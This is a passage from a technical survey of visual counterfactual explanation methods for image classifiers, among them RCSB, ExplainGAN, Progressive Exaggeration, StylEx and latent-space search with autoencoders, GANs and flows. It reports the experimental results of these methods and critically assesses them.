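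The regression also detects overdetermination, in which several causes are present and each would have been enough alone. The standard example is a firing squad whose soldiers all hit the prisoner. In one X-ray, the formula gives the healthy version a score of −4.9, and a probability of disease above 0.99 requires a score of 4.6. Putting back one diseased segment adds 11.7, which is enough to pass the threshold, and putting back a different segment alone would also be enough. White and colleagues found this pattern in 17% of the X-rays. A search for the smallest supporting region would probably miss it, because one sufficient segment meets the search's criterion and adding a second increases the size penalty.

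White and colleagues tested their method against Grad-CAM and two methods that use plainer replacements, but not against FIDO. They therefore support their criticism of FIDO with argument alone, although their point about missing target classes can be made without an experiment.

### Filling a chosen region with the target class

CLEAR Image generates a whole picture and then takes pieces from it. In *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025) fix the region first and generate target-class content only inside it. They motivate their approach with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had changed until the classifier labelled it "bulbul". The method had altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change had affected the classification.

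Let $R$ be 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The task is to draw a picture $x'$ from

$$p\big(x' \;\big|\; \arg\max_k f_k(x') = t,\;\; (1-R)\odot x' = (1-R)\odot x\big).$$

The first condition demands the target class $t$, and the second leaves everything outside the region as it was.

Sobieski and colleagues use a Schrödinger bridge as their generator, a relative of the diffusion model that learns a path between two collections of images. Liu and colleagues had trained this one to turn ImageNet photographs with holes into complete ones. The bridge starts with noise only in the hole, so the classifier can use the intact surroundings at every step, whereas an ordinary diffusion model starts from noise everywhere and leaves the classifier with no usable image in the early steps. Sobieski and colleagues call the combined method a Region-constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridge (RCSB).

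The process takes 100 steps, and the index $n$ counts down from $N$ to 1. At each step the bridge predicts the finished picture $\hat{x}_0$ from the current, partly noisy picture $x_n$. The classifier scores that prediction, and the computer calculates how each pixel of $x_n$ would have to change to make the target class more likely. The next picture is

$$x_{n-1} = \mu_{n-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \bar{\mu}_{n-1}\Big(x_n + s\,\frac{\bar{g}_n}{\|\bar{g}_N\|}\Big).$$

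Here $\bar{g}_n$ is the classifier's gradient, smoothed over successive steps, and the length of the first gradient, $\|\bar{g}_N\|$, sets the scale. The number $s$ controls how strongly the classifier influences the process. The weights $\mu$ and $\bar{\mu}$ sum to one and shift towards the bridge's prediction as the process ends. This weakens the classifier's influence in the last steps, when adversarial detail could appear. The process can also start partway, from a mixture of noise and the original content, so that the new content keeps the old structure.

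The region can come from three sources. By default, a saliency method scores every pixel, the program adds up the scores within small square cells, and the highest-scoring cells make up the region. A segmentation model can instead outline an object the user names, or the user can paint the region by hand. Other methods also restrict the region that changes. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to identify the part to modify before editing it, while *MaskDiME* adapts the region during diffusion.

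Sobieski and colleagues tested RCSB on three pairs of ImageNet classes with a ResNet-50, using about 2,000 images per pair. They measured realism with FID, which uses another network's representations to compare the statistics of two sets of images. A lower FID means a closer match to the originals. DVCE, a diffusion method that changes the whole image, had the best FID of the earlier methods. Each cell of the table gives the FID, followed by the share of images classified as the target class.

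| Pair of classes | RCSB, 10% of the picture | RCSB, 30% of the picture | DVCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 8.0; 94.7% | 13.0; 99.7% | 33.1; 57.8% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 17.2; 100% | 30.2; 100% | 46.9; 99.0% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 23.0; 100% | 41.1; 100% | 46.6; 98.5% |

RCSB reaches the target class more often, most clearly for zebras and horses. Realism is harder to compare because a 10% region leaves 90% of each photograph unchanged, which Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge may skew FID. The lead shrinks as the region grows, and for cats it almost disappears at 30%.

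The generator also limits how large a region the method can handle. The bridge was trained on holes covering 20% to 30% of the picture, and its results get worse when the hole covers more than 40% to 45%. In the test with outlined objects, Sobieski and colleagues discarded every image whose object filled more than 40% of the frame, which would exclude many close-ups.

### What a fixed region says about causes

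Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, concluded that their method lets a user "infer causally about the model's reasoning". This is right in a narrow sense. If only a bird's head changes and the classifier's answer becomes "bulbul", the change to the head caused the new answer.

This does not mean that the head was the reason for the original answer, or that the head alone explains the new one. The published version keeps the causal claim but adds a discussion of its limits. For instance, a red eye might count towards "bulbul" only when combined with plumage already in the picture. The classifier may also rely on a misleading cue that the edit did not change. Sobieski and colleagues warn that a neat, well-placed region can make users overconfident.

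Their own experiments give a stronger reason for caution, because they show that success in a given region is weak evidence that the region is special. When they chose regions at random, covering 10% to 20% of the picture, the method still reached the target class in 87.6% of cases for zebras and horses and in about 97% for the other two pairs. When they excluded all pixels that the saliency method ranked above the 40th percentile, the success rate was still 77.7% for zebras and horses and about 93% for the others. They present these results as proof of versatility. In one photograph of a cat, changing either the paws or the snout was enough for "tiger". Showing that the snout matters more than other places would require a comparison with edits of the same size elsewhere.

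The user studies are inconclusive. Of 15 participants with a background in machine learning, 13 found the region-constrained pictures more useful than DVCE's for understanding the classifier, but the pictures came from the paper's own figures. In a second study, 11 people reported in 80% of cases, on average, that they had identified the features that would correct a misclassification. Neither study tested whether participants could predict the classifier's output on a new picture.

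It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the visible content. RCSB reached the target class for 94.7% of zebras and horses on the ordinary ResNet-50, but the same settings succeeded in only 36.2% of cases on an adversarially robust one, and the FID rose from 8.0 to 47.5. Sobieski and colleagues attribute the drop to not having tuned the settings for that network. Some successful edits on the ordinary network may also depend on faint pixel patterns that the robust network ignores. The method succeeded in 94.0% of cases on another network that they describe as robust, but that network comes from work on robustness to common image corruptions rather than adversarial changes.

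## Training a GAN to carry images across the decision boundary

Infilling methods need to be given a region to change, but a network can learn both where to make the change and what to put there. *ExplainGAN* (Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) trains a GAN for one particular classifier. The GAN takes a photograph and returns a version from the other side of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the classifier's answer switches from one class to the other. It also returns a mask that marks the changed pixels. After training, explaining a new picture takes a single pass through the network, with no search.

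### How ExplainGAN builds an image

ExplainGAN works with classifiers that choose between two classes, 0 and 1. Samangouei and colleagues first run the classifier on a large collection of images and sort them by predicted class. A misclassified image stays with its predicted class because the aim is to explain the classifier's predictions, not the true labels.

Each pile has its own encoder, and both encoders feed the same decoder $G$. For an image $x$ from pile 0 with the latent code $z = E_0(x)$, the decoder produces three outputs:

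- a reconstruction $G_0(z)$, which should look like $x$;
- a transformed image $G_1(z)$, which should look like a member of pile 1;
- a mask $m = G_m(z)$, with a value near 1 for each pixel that should change and near 0 for the rest.

The counterfactual image is a composite that applies the transformation only inside the mask:

$$C_1(x) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot G_1(z).$$

Images from pile 1 go through the same process with the classes swapped. FIDO used the same formula with a ready-made GAN, whereas ExplainGAN trains one network to learn the mask and the new content together. The composite keeps the photograph's original pixels outside the mask, so the compression removes no detail there.

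### The training losses and the mask priors

The encoders and the decoder train against two discriminators, $D_0$ and $D_1$, one for each class:

$$\min_{G, E_0, E_1} \; \max_{D_0, D_1} \; L_{\text{GAN}} + L_{\text{classifier}} + L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{prior}}.$$

The GAN loss trains $D_1$ to distinguish real pile 1 images from reconstructions of pile 1 images and from transformed images and composites made from pile 0. The decoder learns to make all three indistinguishable from the real images, so a transformed image must resemble the photographs that this classifier puts in class 1.

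The classifier loss for an image $x$ from pile 0 is $-\log F(C_1(x))$, where $F$ is the classifier's probability for class 1. The loss is low when the classifier confidently puts the composite $C_1(x)$ in class 1. It applies only to composites, which are the images the user will see, so training pushes those images to cross the decision boundary. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between $x$ and $G_0(z)$. It forces the latent code to retain details of the original that the transformed image can reuse.

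A network could satisfy all three losses by changing the whole image. Samangouei and colleagues wanted changes that a person could locate and see, so they added four penalties on the mask. In the table, $n$ is the number of pixels.

| Mask prior | Penalty | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | $\lVert (1-m) \odot (x - G_1(z)) \rVert^2$ | The mask should account for every change |
| Count | $\max(\lVert m \rVert_1 / n,\; \kappa)$ | Only a limited share of the picture should change |
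| Smoothness | $\lvert \nabla m \rvert$ | The change should form compact patches, not scattered specks |
| Entropy | $\lVert \min(m,\, 1-m) \rVert$ | Each pixel should either change or stay as it is |

The constant $\kappa$ in the count prior is a rough guess at the share of the picture that should change. Below that share, shrinking the mask brings no further reward, so the prior does not push the network to reduce the change to one or two pixels. The entropy prior discourages masks with intermediate values everywhere, which would blend a faint trace of the transformed image into the whole photograph.

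None of the four priors depends on the classifier. Together they are an edit rule that the network learns during training, instead of one applied afterwards. Samangouei and colleagues kept most of the loss weights the same for all their datasets, but they had to adjust $\kappa$ and the weight of the smoothness prior. The size and compactness of the changes therefore partly reflect the settings they chose.

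### Glasses, moustaches and heart chambers

The experiments used pairs of classes from four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small clothing pictures), CelebA (celebrity photographs), and a new set of 72,000 heart ultrasound images. Of the ultrasound images, 2,000 were for training the classifier, 60,000 for training ExplainGAN, 4,000 for tuning, and 6,000 for testing.

On faces, the masks closely traced the glasses or moustache that the network added or removed. One mask excluded the hair that fell in front of a pair of glasses. The ultrasound classifier had to distinguish two-chamber views of the heart from four-chamber views. For this classifier, the changes centred on the right ventricle and the outline of the sac around the heart, and mostly spared the right atrium. Samangouei and colleagues concluded that the classifier relies mainly on the ventricle and not on the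 atrium.

That hypothesis is specific and useful, but the pictures don't establish it. The count prior penalises large masks, and changing the ventricle may have been enough to reverse the classifier's answer. A classifier that responds to both chambers could have led to the same pictures.

Samangouei and colleagues also treated the masks as saliency maps and replaced the marked segments with random noise. This lowered the classifier's score about as much as using the best of five saliency methods did. They don't report how often the composites changed the classifier's prediction, which is the most basic check on a counterfactual image.

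### Substitutability

Their main measure is how well generated images can stand in for real ones as training data. They replace the real training images of a class with generated images, train a new classifier on the altered set, and test it on real images. If the original set gives an accuracy of $S$ and the altered set gives $R\%$ of $S$, the generated images are $R\%$ substitutable. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, after they replaced one class at a time.

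| Pair of classes | All real | First class transformed | Second class transformed | First class composite | Second class composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound: two and four chambers | 99.6 | 95.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 95.6 |
| Digits: 3 and 8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 98.9 |
| Faces: without and with glasses | 96.5 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 96.05 | 96.2 |
| Faces: without and with moustache | 83.9 | 76.65 | 75.2 | 74.05 | 71.4 |
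| Clothes: coat and pullover | 94.1 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 84.8 | 69.1 |

The method succeeds on ultrasound images, which score 95.5% and 94.2% against a ceiling of 99.6%, but fails on coats and pullovers, which score 75.8% and 73.7% against 94.1%. The substitutability scores for coats and pullovers, 81% and 78%, make the result look better than it is. Guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% accuracy, so even worthless images would be about 53% substitutable. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge the weak results on moustaches and hair colour, but the drop for coats and pullovers is larger.

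Composites matter more than transformed images because they are what the user sees, but they can yield lower accuracy. When generated images replaced both ultrasound classes, accuracy was 97.3% with transformed images and 91.4% with composites.

Substitutability also tests the images rather than what the explained classifier relies on. The score comes from a new classifier, which can use anything that separates the two sets of training images. With the earlier classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies by the snow, a GAN that turned the husky into a wolf and also added snow would probably score very well. The user would see a convincing wolf but would not learn that the explained classifier had used only the snow.

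### A knob for the classifier's output

ExplainGAN changes an image from one class to the other in one step. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) instead generate a series of images in which the classifier's probability gradually rises or falls, which they compare to turning a tuning knob.

They divide the range of the classifier's probability, from 0 to 1, into equal bins of width $\delta$, and give the generator the number of the bin it should aim for. If $f(x)$ is the probability for the original image, the picture one step further on is

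$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\; c_f(x, \delta)\big),$$

where $E$ is an encoder and $c_f(x,\delta)$ is the number of the bin that contains $f(x) + \delta$. Larger changes use bins further away.

The classifier affects training in two ways. The discriminator receives each real photograph with the bin that the classifier's output falls into, so a picture generated for a high bin has to resemble photographs with high scores. The loss also includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the requested output and the classifier's actual output on $x_\delta$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other.

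Two further loss terms help preserve the rest of the image. They train the generator to return the original image when no change is requested and when a change is followed by its reverse. These terms have a weight of 100, while the GAN and classifier terms have a weight of 1.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on CelebA faces and chest X-rays, and compared it with xGEM, which searches the latent codes of a variational autoencoder trained without the classifier. For smiles, the method's FID was 35.8 and xGEM's was 106.3. A face recognition network matched 85.3% of the pictures with a changed smile, and 72.2% of those with a changed age, to the person in the original. It matched none of xGEM's faces, which were blurry.

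The method preserved identity much less well in the X-rays. In the encoder's latent space, only 27.9% of the generated X-rays were closer to their own original than to any other generated X-ray. Singla and colleagues write that the method had difficulty preserving the collar bones and breast anatomy. A doctor comparing an original X-ray with its generated version would see differences unrelated to the diagnosis.

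### Heart size and a biased smile classifier

One of the X-ray classifiers detected cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, so Singla and colleagues could check its counterfactuals against medical knowledge. They outlined the heart in each image and found that it grew as the requested probability of cardiomegaly rose. Heart size differed significantly between the originals and their counterfactuals ($p \ll 0.001$). Generated healthy hearts didn't differ significantly in size from real healthy hearts at the 1% level, but generated enlarged hearts did differ from real enlarged ones.

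This check shows that the pictures agree with the definition of the disease, but it can't show that they agree with the classifier, because a GAN that had learned only how the two groups of patients differ would also enlarge the heart.

A more informative experiment used a deliberately biased classifier. Singla and colleagues trained one smile classifier on photographs in which every smiling person was a man, and another on photographs balanced by gender. When the method removed a smile, 35% of the pictures made for the biased classifier also changed gender, according to a separate gender classifier, compared with 8% for the unbiased one. When it added a smile, the figures were 12% and 7%. So the pictures depended on the classifier, although they don't state whether both GANs trained on the same photographs. They note that a GAN trained on biased data would reproduce the bias.

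People rarely noticed the fault. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the pictures and chose whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. For the biased classifier, they chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time. The paper reports 93.75% accuracy for this task, but it counts "smile" as the right answer for both classifiers, so every missed bias is scored as correct. Singla and colleagues point out that the workers detected a gender change about as often as the gender classifier did, and that a user would normally have no unbiased classifier for comparison.

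The workers did better when they only had to name the attribute that was changing. They were right 99% of the time for smiles, 87% for beards, 72% for age and 50% for a fringe.

### StylEx: one attribute at a time

A generator that makes a face look older may add glasses, grey hair and wrinkles at once, so the user can't tell which of them the classifier responded to. Oran Lang and colleagues at Google designed StylEx to separate such attributes, and presented it in *Explaining in Style* (2021).

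StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN that controls the layers of its generator through a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Wu and colleagues had observed that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute. But a standard StyleGAN2 trains without a classifier, so it may have no coordinate for the detail a given classifier uses.

The StylEx team therefore brought the classifier into training. An encoder compresses the image $x$ into a latent code $E(x)$, and StylEx appends the classifier's output $C(x)$ to it before computing the style coordinates. The generator then tries to rebuild the image as $x'$. Besides the usual GAN loss and several measures of similarity between $x'$ and $x$, the training includes

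$$L_{\text{cls}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\,\big].$$

This term is low when the classifier's output for the reconstruction is close to its output for the original. If the generator leaves out a small lesion that the classifier relies on, the output changes and the loss rises.

Nothing in this training asks for a change of class. The changes come from a search afterwards, which the team calls AttFind:

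1. Take a set of images that the classifier does not put in the target class. In each of them, shift every style coordinate up and down and record how much the target class's score changes.
2. Average the changes over all images, and discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
3. Keep the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect, and set aside the images in which it had a large effect.
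4. Repeat with the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

For a single photograph, StylEx can show the most influential attributes separately. It can also combine them, adding the attribute with the largest further effect at each step, until the classification changes.

### Can people recognise the attributes?

In the first StylEx user study, participants watched four short animations. The two on the left showed one attribute changing, and participants had to pick which of the two on the right showed the same attribute. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 98.3% of the time for a classifier of perceived age, 96% for perceived gender, 93.3% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% for sick and healthy leaves. With coordinates that Wu and colleagues' method selected from a standard StyleGAN2, they were right 85%, 78.3%, 65% and 91% of the time, respectively.

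In the second study, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. All but one of the StylEx attributes had a word that appeared in every description, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu and colleagues' method. For example, everyone used "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier.

*[Re] Explaining in Style* (Van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) repeated both studies with 30 people each. Accuracy was 97.8% for perceived age and 94% for perceived gender, close to the original figures. This confirms that people can recognise the attributes, but they came from the original team's trained weights and published animations.

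The training was harder to reproduce. The original team had released no training code, and told van de Geijn and colleagues that training took about a week on eight graphics cards. When van de Geijn and colleagues tried it on small pictures of the digits 8 and 9, training was unstable. One model converged, but its classifier labeled every image an 8, so the model had effectively trained without a classifier. They therefore could not test whether classifier-based training shapes the attributes.

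A separate replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, did retrain StylEx on three datasets, at lower resolution. It supported the original claims "to a certain degree" in a study with 54 people. It also found that FID gets worse as a counterfactual changes more attributes, which is a problem for classes that look very different and so need many changes. In the original study, changing up to ten attributes reversed the classifier's answer for only 25% of the cat and dog pictures, and reversing 94% took 40 attributes.

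### Eyeliner and blood tests

StylEx may be most useful for finding cues that nobody thought to look for. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied it to eight prediction tasks on chest X-rays and on photographs of the retina and the outside of the eye. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then looked at the resulting attributes and proposed reasons why each one might affect the classifier.

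Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. Others pointed to problems in the data. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin, which is common in women of reproductive age. It also raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, so the panel suspected that make-up was a proxy for sex. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected the prediction of abnormality, perhaps because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and exposure varies more on those machines.

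A thicker corneal arcus lowered the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. This was medically unexpected, because the arcus, a pale ring, becomes more common with age, and blood sugar also tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, and the panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy.

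These explanations are hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues state that the method wasn't designed to establish causes. For some attributes, the experts could see that something changed but couldn't describe or explain it. Large shifts in a coordinate sometimes produced unrealistic images. StyleGAN also does poorly with pictures whose backgrounds, poses and distances vary widely, such as photographs of skin conditions. Lang and colleagues recommend the workflow for studying models and datasets, but caution that it may not consistently explain a classifier's prediction for an individual patient.

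### What the classifier contributes to the changes

All three methods train a GAN with the classifier's help, but they use the classifier at different points.

| Method | What the GAN receives from the classifier | What the classifier loss requires | Who or what selects the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainGAN | Two piles of images, sorted by its answers | The composite gets the other class | The trained decoder, within the mask priors |
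| Progressive Exaggeration | A probability bin for each image | The new image gets the requested probability | The trained generator |
| StylEx | Its output for each image, as an input | The reconstruction keeps the original's output | A search that measures the classifier's response |

ExplainGAN gives the classifier the least detailed role. If the classifier is accurate, the two groups it sorts images into nearly match the true classes, and the GAN loss rewards any difference between them, whether or not the classifier uses it. The ultrasound GAN was also trained on 30 times as many images as the classifier, so it could learn differences between the two heart views that the classifier had not learned.

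Samangouei and colleagues report no version of ExplainGAN without the classifier loss, but they compare it with CycleGAN, a general method for translating one collection of images into another without a classifier loss. In the substitutability test on ultrasound images, CycleGAN did almost as well as ExplainGAN for one class (94% accuracy against 95.5%) but much worse for the other (64% against 94.2%).

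Singla and colleagues removed the classifier term in the perceived-age task. The FID improved from 53.4 to 44.9, and the share of faces that kept their identity rose from 72.2% to 99.4%. A generator that ignores the requested output can leave the face almost unchanged, which would explain both gains. Scores for realism and identity evidently can't show whether the classifier shaped the change. The experiment with the biased smile classifier is better evidence, because using a different classifier produced different pictures.

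StylEx offers the most direct measurement. Its developers altered up to ten attributes in each of 1,000 images and counted how many images changed class. They varied the classifier's role across three setups. The first used Wu and colleagues' method, which picks the coordinates that differ most between the classes, on a standard StyleGAN2. The other two used AttFind, which picks coordinates by the classifier's response, on a GAN trained without the classifier and on one trained with it.

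| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection | AttFind, GAN trained without the classifier | AttFind, GAN trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Diabetic swelling of the retina | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

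On faces, training with the classifier added less than one percentage point because a standard GAN already generates glasses and grey hair. Nearly all of the gain came from using the classifier to identify which coordinates mattered. On retinas, the search achieved nothing without the classifier in training, because the standard GAN generated only healthy-looking eyes.

The retina result shows that the classifier can determine which details a generator learns to draw, but not that people can see those details. A faint pattern that only the classifier detects could also change the predicted class. The team reports that the top retinal attributes match known signs of the disease, but its user studies didn't include the retinal images.

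## Searching the latent space of an autoencoder or GAN

ExplainGAN and StylEx each need a new GAN for every classifier. To reduce training, other methods train one generator, on images alone, and reuse it for any number of classifiers. For each classifier, they search the generator's latent codes for an image that changes the classifier's output. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018) did this with a variational autoencoder.

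### Encode, move, decode

For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the xGEMs search has three steps:

1. The encoder $E$ turns $x$ into a latent code $z_0 = E(x)$.
2. The generator $G$ produces a picture from the current code, the classifier scores it, and the computer shifts the numbers in the code slightly to lower the loss.
3. Step 2 repeats until the classifier gives $G(z)$ the target class. That picture is the counterfactual image.

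The quantity to minimise is

$$\min_{z}\; d\big(x, G(z)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(G(z)),\,t\big).$$

These are the two terms of Wachter and colleagues' definition, but the search changes the latent code instead of the pixels, so it can only reach images that the generator can produce. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with points that all lie on a parabola. Their search follows the curve across the decision boundary, while an adversarial search leaves the curve.

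Their handwritten digits show that staying near realistic images isn't enough. One search from a 5 towards a 7 produced intermediate images that look like a 7 to a person but that the classifier labelled 8. Another search, from a 7 towards a 6, ended at a 0 that the classifier labelled 6. These results help find faults in the classifier, but they would teach a user little about what makes a digit a 6.

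### Searching over named attributes

The numbers in a latent code usually have no names, so the user has to work out from the pictures what changed. Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, also tried a search over named attributes. They used AttGAN, a GAN that takes a photograph and a list of attribute values, such as hair colour or glasses, and redraws the photograph to match. With $A$ for the list, the search minimises

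$$\min_{A}\; \lambda\,\ell\big(f(G(x, A)),\,t\big) + \|x - G(x, A)\|_1.$$

The result is a picture and a list of how much each attribute changed. Liu and colleagues applied this to a classifier that labels faces young or old. AttGAN has its own young/old setting, and a search that simply changed it would have explained nothing, so they held that setting constant and searched over the other 12 attributes.

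The classifier labelled three women young, and the "old" versions of all three wore glasses. Glasses were also much more common among the people labelled old in the training data, so the classifier may well have learned this association. However, three faces are only weak evidence, and the search covers only 12 attributes, so it would miss any other cue the classifier relied on, such as lighting.

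### What the generator does to the gradient

The generator's effect on the search follows from the chain rule. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the pixels. A search over pixels would move the image by $\eta g$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the code, with one row per pixel value and one column per number in the code.

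The gradient with respect to the code is $J^{\top} g$. Leaving aside the distance term, the search moves the code by $\eta J^{\top} g$, and the picture changes to

$$G(z + \eta J^{\top} g) \;\approx\; G(z) + \eta\, J J^{\top} g.$$

The generator therefore replaces $g$ with $JJ^{\top} g$. Each column of $J$ shows how the picture changes when one number in the code changes. Multiplying by $J^{\top}$ removes any part of the gradient that is perpendicular to every column. In the xGEMs digit experiment, a picture had 784 pixels and a code had 100 numbers, so the search lost at least 684 independent directions at every step. It cannot use adversarial noise in those directions. For the same reason, two classifiers that differ only in those directions would get the same counterfactual.

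The generator also reweights the directions that remain. Any matrix can be written as $J = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, where the columns $u_i$ of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the space of images and the diagonal entries $\sigma_i$ of $\Sigma$ say how strongly the code moves the picture along each of them. Then

$$JJ^{\top} = U \Sigma^2 U^{\top},$$

so the part of the gradient along $u_i$ is multiplied by $\sigma_i^2$. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 10 for hair colour and 0.1 for a small scar, and that the classifier is equally sensitive to both. The search then changes the hair 10,000 times as much as the scar. A large change in the counterfactual may mean that the classifier responds strongly to the feature, or only that the generator can vary it easily.

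### Invertible generators and the distance from real images

Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, derive the same formula and ask when it keeps the search near the data manifold. They prefer to use a normalising flow as the generator, which is a network in which every step can be reversed exactly. Each image has exactly one code, with as many numbers as the image has pixel values, and decoding that code returns the image unchanged.

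No direction vanishes completely in a flow, so the argument depends on the weights $\sigma_i^2$. Dombrowski and colleagues assume that real images fill a thin layer of thickness $\delta$ around the manifold. They prove that for a well-trained flow, the weights of the directions leading out of the layer shrink to zero as $\delta$ does. Roughly, the flow must squeeze a range of codes into the thickness of the layer, so moving through that range hardly changes the image. A second theorem covers autoencoders and GANs, but it assumes that the generator can produce every image on the manifold, which real generators often can't do.

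They first tested the theory on points along a helix in three dimensions, where the distance to the manifold can be calculated exactly. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance was 2.34 for searches over the raw coordinates and 0.01 for searches over the flow's codes.

In a 2022 preprint, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues searched for "blond" versions of CelebA faces with other hair colours, up to a confidence of 0.99. The pixel search moved the images an average of 2.84 in pixel distance and 474 in the flow's latent space, while the latent search moved them 19.1 in pixel distance but only 138 in latent space. The faint noise from the pixel search is thus the smaller change when measured in pixels and the larger one when measured in latent codes, which is why the search finds different images depending on the space it uses.

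Dombrowski and colleagues also tested the pictures on a simpler, separately trained classifier, which assigned the target class to the latent counterfactuals much more often than to the adversarial examples. Since noise made to fool one network often fails on another, this is good evidence that the pictures contain features of the target class. But it isn't evidence that the original classifier relies on those features, because a flow that always drew convincing blond hair would pass the test with many different classifiers.

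Flows need a lot of memory for large images. For faces of 1024 by 1024 pixels, Dombrowski and colleagues used a StyleGAN instead and shrank its output to 64 by 64 before classifying it. The classifier thus received one pixel for every 256 that the user saw, and much of the fine detail in the counterfactual could not have affected its prediction.

### Changes that happen before the search starts

Autoencoders and GANs don't return the original image exactly, so decoding $z_0$ already changes the picture. The total change in the target class's score is

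$$f_t(x') - f_t(x) = \underbrace{f_t(G(z_0)) - f_t(x)}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{f_t(x') - f_t(G(z_0))}_{\text{search}}.$$

If a classifier detects a disease by a small lesion and the autoencoder blurs that lesion away, the classifier may label the reconstruction "healthy" before the search begins. The user should see the reconstruction and its score as well as the original. A difference map can hide the problem. For GANs, Dombrowski and colleagues subtracted the counterfactual from the reconstruction, so their maps leave out whatever the reconstruction had already lost. In one face image the GAN reproduced an arm poorly, and in another it altered a detailed background. The search then changed the backgrounds even more.

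Variational autoencoders also blur fine detail, as the xGEM faces in Singla and colleagues' comparison showed. If a classifier relies on skin texture, images from such an autoencoder can't reveal that reliance.

A generator may also be unable to draw a whole class or feature. If the search then fails, as it did with the standard GAN that drew only healthy retinas, the user at least notices. A worse case is a generator that can draw a minor cue but not the classifier's main one. The search may then reach the target class through the minor cue and produce a valid, realistic image that misleads the user about which cue matters most to the classifier.

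### Attributes that move together

Joshi and colleagues used xGEMs to look for gender bias in two classifiers that tell black hair from blond. One was trained on all suitable CelebA photographs, and the other on a set in which everyone with black hair was a man and everyone with blond hair was a woman. The researchers generated counterfactuals with the other hair colour and used a third classifier to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed.

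| Original photograph | Gender changed, ordinary classifier | Gender changed, biased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Men with black hair | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Women with black hair | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Men with blond hair | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Women with blond hair | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The overall difference suggests that the search responds to the classifier. But the search also turned nearly half of the black-haired men into women when it used the ordinary classifier, which was 99.3% accurate. That classifier may have learned to use gender too, or the autoencoder may have learned that blond hair usually goes with a female face and so changed both together. We can't tell from the counterfactuals which explanation is right.

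Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, trace this confusion to the order of the search. A method that first looks for a different answer and then identifies what changed may find changes that only accompany the true cause. They propose choosing the change first and then observing the classifier, for example by asking how its prediction of a woman's gender would change if she had a beard.

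This requires a causal model of the factors in the picture. Each factor $X_i$ is a function of its direct causes $\text{Pa}_i$ and a random term $\epsilon_i$ that covers everything else:

$$X_i = h_i(\text{Pa}_i, \epsilon_i).$$

To make a counterfactual, the method infers the random terms from the original picture, sets the chosen factor to its new value, and recalculates only the factors that depend on it. An image generator then produces the resulting picture for the classifier. If age causes grey hair, setting the hair to grey does not change the person's age, but setting the age to 70 may also turn the hair grey. The classifier's response to a change in age can therefore reflect changes in several visible features.

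The argument is sound, but the method requires a known causal graph and labels for the factors in every training image. The generator must also make the requested change while preserving everything that the graph leaves out, and Parafita and Vitrià found the generators of the time inadequate for this. *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (2024) carries out the same steps with a diffusion model. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) tests such methods on digits with known causal rules. In these tests, an earlier method, DiffSCM, preserved the digits' identity best because it often failed to make the requested change.

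### Training the classifier on the codes

Latent search can still produce nonsense, even with a network as simple as a digit classifier. Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, used REVISE, a later version of the xGEMs search, to turn a 5 into a 1. The resulting shape looks like no digit, but the classifier's confidence was at least 0.99, even though they had trained it adversarially to make it robust.

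Their explanation starts with the empty space between classes, which Freiesleben also described. A classifier trained on pixels can put a steep boundary anywhere in that space. The autoencoder compresses the space into thin layers between large regions of realistic digits, so a short move in the latent space can enter a layer of unrealistic pictures, where the target probability jumps almost to 1 and the search stops. Averaging 50 classifiers barely helped.

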